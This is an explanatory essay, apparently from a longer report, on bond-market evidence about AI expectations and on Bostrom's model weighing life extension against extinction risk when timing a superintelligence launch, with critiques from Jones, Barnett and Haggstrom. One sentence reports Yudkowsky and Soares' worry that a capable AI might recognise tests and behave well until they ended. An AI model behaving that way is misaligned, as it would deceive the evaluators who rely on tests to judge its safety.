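Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might be more informative than their answers to a survey. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer a higher rate to attract savings.

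Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, which rises with the chance of extinction. The last term, *σ*, measures how willing people are to consume less now in exchange for more later. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while the 30% growth that some people expect from AI gives 31%. A 1% chance of extinction each year would add about one percentage point to the interest rate.

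In early 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are much better evidence against explosive growth than against a moderate risk of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year, which would raise ten-year rates by about one percentage point. American ten-year real rates rose by more than two points in 2022 alone, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. Expecting a longer life should lower rates, because people would have more years to save for. Investors who took both extinction and life extension seriously might therefore have little noticeable effect on bond rates.

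Another objection is that investors may not profit from being right about AI. According to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an investor who bets on AI arriving soon ties up money until they are dead or so rich that the gains hardly matter. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information.) The investor could still profit if other people came to share their view before then, but would have to guess when. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, adds that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

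The theory may not hold for growth either. Chow and colleagues note that if AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Models differ on whether transformative AI would raise or lower rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates should rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if each household's control of AI labour will depend on its wealth. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe investments falls to near zero.

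In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond markets react to AI news. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds (the returns investors get for holding them) fell around these dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner.

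Investors seem to be reacting to AI, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release lowered either the annual growth investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. That outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything, and bond market data can't distinguish between the two.

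Yields might have fallen for other reasons. The gains from AI may go mainly to rich people, who save more of their income and put those savings into safe bonds. Or faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation Kung and Paron give in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), complicates all these accounts because it found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

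## Would the hope of longer life justify accepting a risk of extinction?

Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, but might also let people live for centuries, has to decide whether they want anyone to build it. The answer depends on how likely each outcome is, how valuable longer lives are, whether waiting would make AI safer, and whose lives count. Bostrom works through this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026).

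### How Bostrom reaches a break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and these risks add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will bring many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is a poor comparison because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas people will still die if they refuse to build superintelligence, as about 170,000 do every day.

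He asks only what would be best for people who are already alive, a stance philosophers call "person-affecting." From an "impersonal" stance, extinction would be far worse, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. He leaves the impersonal analysis for another time, along with stranger questions such as whether the world is a simulation.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. It takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six, because the chance is one in six each time. Likewise, someone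 with a 0.07% chance of dying each year will live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 90% risk of everyone dying at once, for example, people would still live another 140 years on average.

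Bostrom doesn't present a 97% risk of extinction as acceptable. He told one reader that the simple model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and he advises people not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### What if survivors don't live for 1,400 years?

The 97% figure assumes that any superintelligence that spares people will also stop them ageing. Nobody has yet shown that a treatment can stop ageing in humans. Bostrom also considers a case in which survivors live another 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves untreatable. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

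Someone could also be unsure which of these futures to expect. If survivors have a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 90% chance of living the usual 40, their average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. If the chance of 1,400 years is only 1%, the average is 53.6 years and the break-even risk is about 25%.

These figures give a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as one next year. Many people care more about the near future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life counts half as much if it is 23 years away and about a twentieth as much if it is a century away. An average of 1,400 years of life is then worth about 33 years of life today, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The break-even risk in Bostrom's original case falls from 97% to 44%.

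The table shows more illustrative calculations with his formulas. The bottom row uses ten extra years of life, the difference between the LEAP experts' forecasts of American life expectancy in 2100 under rapid and under slow AI progress.

| Average years left if nobody dies in the launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 1,400, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% |
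| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 1% chance of 1,400, otherwise 40 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 20% | 9% |

Doubts about life extension and a preference for the near future each lower the threshold somewhat, and together they can lower it enough to reverse the decision. Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If the true figure were 12%, the gamble would raise undiscounted life expectancy in every row, but with discounting it would be worth taking only in the rows for 1,400 and 60 years.

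### How long would it be worth waiting?

People could build advanced AI now, never, or after researchers have made it safer, but some of them would die during the wait. To model this, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. A typical person has a 50% chance of surviving a launch today. If the launch is delayed a year, the risk is 45% and the person has a 97.5% chance of living until then, so their overall chance of survival is 0.975 × 0.55 = 54%, and waiting is better. If the risk starts at 10%, waiting a year lowers the person's chance from 90% to 0.975 × 0.91 = 89%, so launching immediately is better.

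The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19%. The table gives the best waiting times for several other cases Bostrom considers.

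| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay in developing advanced AI makes sense only when the risk of extinction is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. Very fast progress would soon make the risk low enough to accept, while with very slow progress, people would die waiting for little reduction in risk.

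These results also depend on the longevity premise. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, then under the same formula it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%. Starting from 50%, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, that would take 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by letting the speed of safety research change. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how a stronger one will behave. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it in the research, so he expects fast progress followed by a slowdown. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the next five. A risk of 20% would drop to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8% in the five years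 after that.

This is why Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before putting it to full use. Suppose that AGI is five years away, and that launching it today would carry a 20% risk. In his model, developers who can't speed up their work should pause for about nine months when AGI arrives. If they could get AGI immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch about four and a half years earlier, and the risk at launch would be only about one percentage point higher.

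Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the assumed burst of progress, because they think a very capable AI might recognise tests and behave well until they were over. A company that paused for 1.3 years would also probably lose its lead unless its rivals paused too, since the leading developer is, according to Bostrom, at most a few months ahead.

He lists many ways a government ban or international agreement could go wrong. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept another when it mattered. It might push research into secret military projects, or let computing power build up so that AI advanced more suddenly afterwards. It might also become permanent. He therefore says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

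People of different ages would also want different launch dates. If safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, the formula implies that an 80-year-old with 8 years left should want to launch once the risk fell below about 54%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait until it fell to about 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose, so a government that prioritized the worst-off would have a reason to launch sooner.

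### How much is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs this benefit against the risk of extinction. He begins with an invented example in which each year of using AI raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain from using AI is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1% risk will then cancel out the 10% gain.

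When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, that extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they should not use AI at all.

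Under the faster assumption, money can also improve a life only up to a limit. If an average American's life today scores 6, unlimited wealth would raise the score only to 7. Jones calculates that even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would then justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%.

Longer life changes this because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". In another version of his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking, where γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

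| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The figures in the lower two rows depend almost entirely on longer life. Jones effectively discounts the future by 1% a year, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% makes a life worth a third more (1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02). That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. If AI made people rich but didn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk would be a few per cent.

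Growiec and Prettner also weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction, but they don't include longer lives. When extra consumption loses its value slowly, they find tolerable risks of between 5.5% and 91%, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much people care about the future. When it loses its value faster (γ = 2), the highest tolerable risk is about 1 in 75,000. This is far below Jones's 4.9% because their formula implies that people today already have almost all the well-being that consumption can provide.

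### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure ageing. He favours faster development because of what AI could do for people alive today, but he thinks it would clearly be worth delaying AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He does not think it would be worth delaying AI by ten years to cut the risk by one point. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during that decade.

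Arithmetic supports both judgements. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in a decade, somewhat fewer than Barnett suggests. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 points | 800 million |
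| 10 years | 620 million | 1 point | 80 million |

On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died during the delay. If it could have saved only a tenth of them, perhaps because treatments took years to test and distribute, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough.

Barnett opposes most delays because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that a pause would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and improved the next version. He thinks AI is becoming safer in the same way, since recent models are better than earlier ones at doing what users want. His argument is reasonable for failures that people survive, but not for the single fatal failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

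### Should future generations count?

Bostrom's results would change greatly if he counted people who haven't been born yet. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billion more people will be born if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves an expected one billion future lives as well as 80 million present ones. Barnett's ten-year delay, which seemed to lose far too many lives to be worthwhile, would then save more than it lost.

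Bostrom himself made this kind of argument in 2003, showing that even very long delays to new technology could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on the subject, was shocked that the new paper mostly favours rushing towards superintelligence. He finds its exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, and holds him responsible for the choice to study their interests first and leave future generations for later.

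In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He suggested it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some influence over a decision, and he thinks it useful to work out what follows from each theory. One critic still objected that society shouldn't base its decisions on the stance. The critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia.

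Barnett, by contrast, argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life might leave the Earth empty, but an AI that killed humanity could build a civilisation of its own and spread through space. He would consider human extinction by AI a terrible disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the loss of every future life. He also argues that nobody can predict how a decision about AI will affect the world over billions of years. He compares relying on such predictions to justifying a war by its benefits in the distant future, which nobody would do.

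The argument about replacement will persuade only people who think an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one. His point about prediction is weaker for extinction than for most policies. It is hard to know what people will be doing in ten thousand years, but if everyone dies this century, no people will be alive then.

Counting future people can also raise the acceptable risk, because they too would benefit from longer lives. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed number of years. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, it doubles the total amount of life in every future century, so someone who wants to maximise that total should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But this assumes that people who turned AI down would never find another way to live longer. If they would find one after 200 years, accepting the risk would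 gain only two centuries of longer lives, while endangering all the centuries that follow.

The people who decide whether to launch advanced AI may not give future generations much weight. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the danger, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

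### Consent and what people want

Surgeons normally need the patient's permission to operate, but a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

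Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism, which he rejects when it could lead to everyone's death.

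Bostrom answered a similar criticism from another reader. He said people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. He also expects that the people or institutions with the most influence over AI won't be the most legitimate ones. When the reader predicted that others would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

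The paper allows that each extra year of life may be worth less than the one before. In its standard version, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. But someone with those preferences would still accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling the years they had left. Bostrom thinks few people would take a 50% chance, and many would probably refuse 40% or much less. If so, the model overstates how willing people are to risk their lives.

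Some people may feel that about 70 years of life is enough. Bostrom suspects that they are picturing old age as it is now, with its pain, illness and loneliness, and that they would feel differently if they and their friends were healthy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. This suggests that very old people still value their lives highly, but the researchers didn't ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

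Bostrom considers how people feel about their families. Grandparents might want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people might want to hurry for the sake of their parents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### A bargain that kills 97% of people

One reader proposed a different bargain, in which an AI would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the other 3% would live for another 1,400 years. Each person would have a 3% chance of survival, the same as if there were a 97% chance that everyone died. Average remaining life is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. The two bargains are therefore equally good in Bostrom's simple model, and he accepts in a footnote to his paper that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

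Most people would find this bargain horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the 240 million survivors could have children. The reader concluded that the gamble must be horrifying too.

Bostrom replied that his later models include considerations that the simple one omits. He also suggested that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. Some people object to unequal outcomes, not just unequal chances, which would count against a bargain that lets a few people live for centuries while everyone else dies.

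The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. In one of them, when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is often when the risk is still about 21%. In expected deaths, that equals the certain loss of about 1.7 billion people. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also less useful to an AI company than to a bystander, because the company would launch the system. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, and he acknowledges that many people's instincts are different.

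### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

The case for hurrying is weaker if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence, because people could then wait for safer AI with less risk of dying first. In an example from Bostrom, doctors find a way to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

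He also models a world where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone launches it. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, the best pause is almost 15 years. The pause stays finite partly because he assumes that a successful launch would also make life twice as good, so people would still lose something by waiting.

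Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely life-extending treatments are, even though he accepts that they could considerably delay the best date for launching superintelligence. He replied, without giving a probability, that progress in longevity medicine had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Barnett is more sceptical because he doubts that medical AI alone could reverse ageing.

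A treatment developed without superintelligence would lower the break-even risk even if it gave people far less than 1,400 years. If it let the average person expect another 100 years instead of 40, the risk would fall only from 97% to 93% in the original model, but from 44% to 23% with a 3% discount rate.
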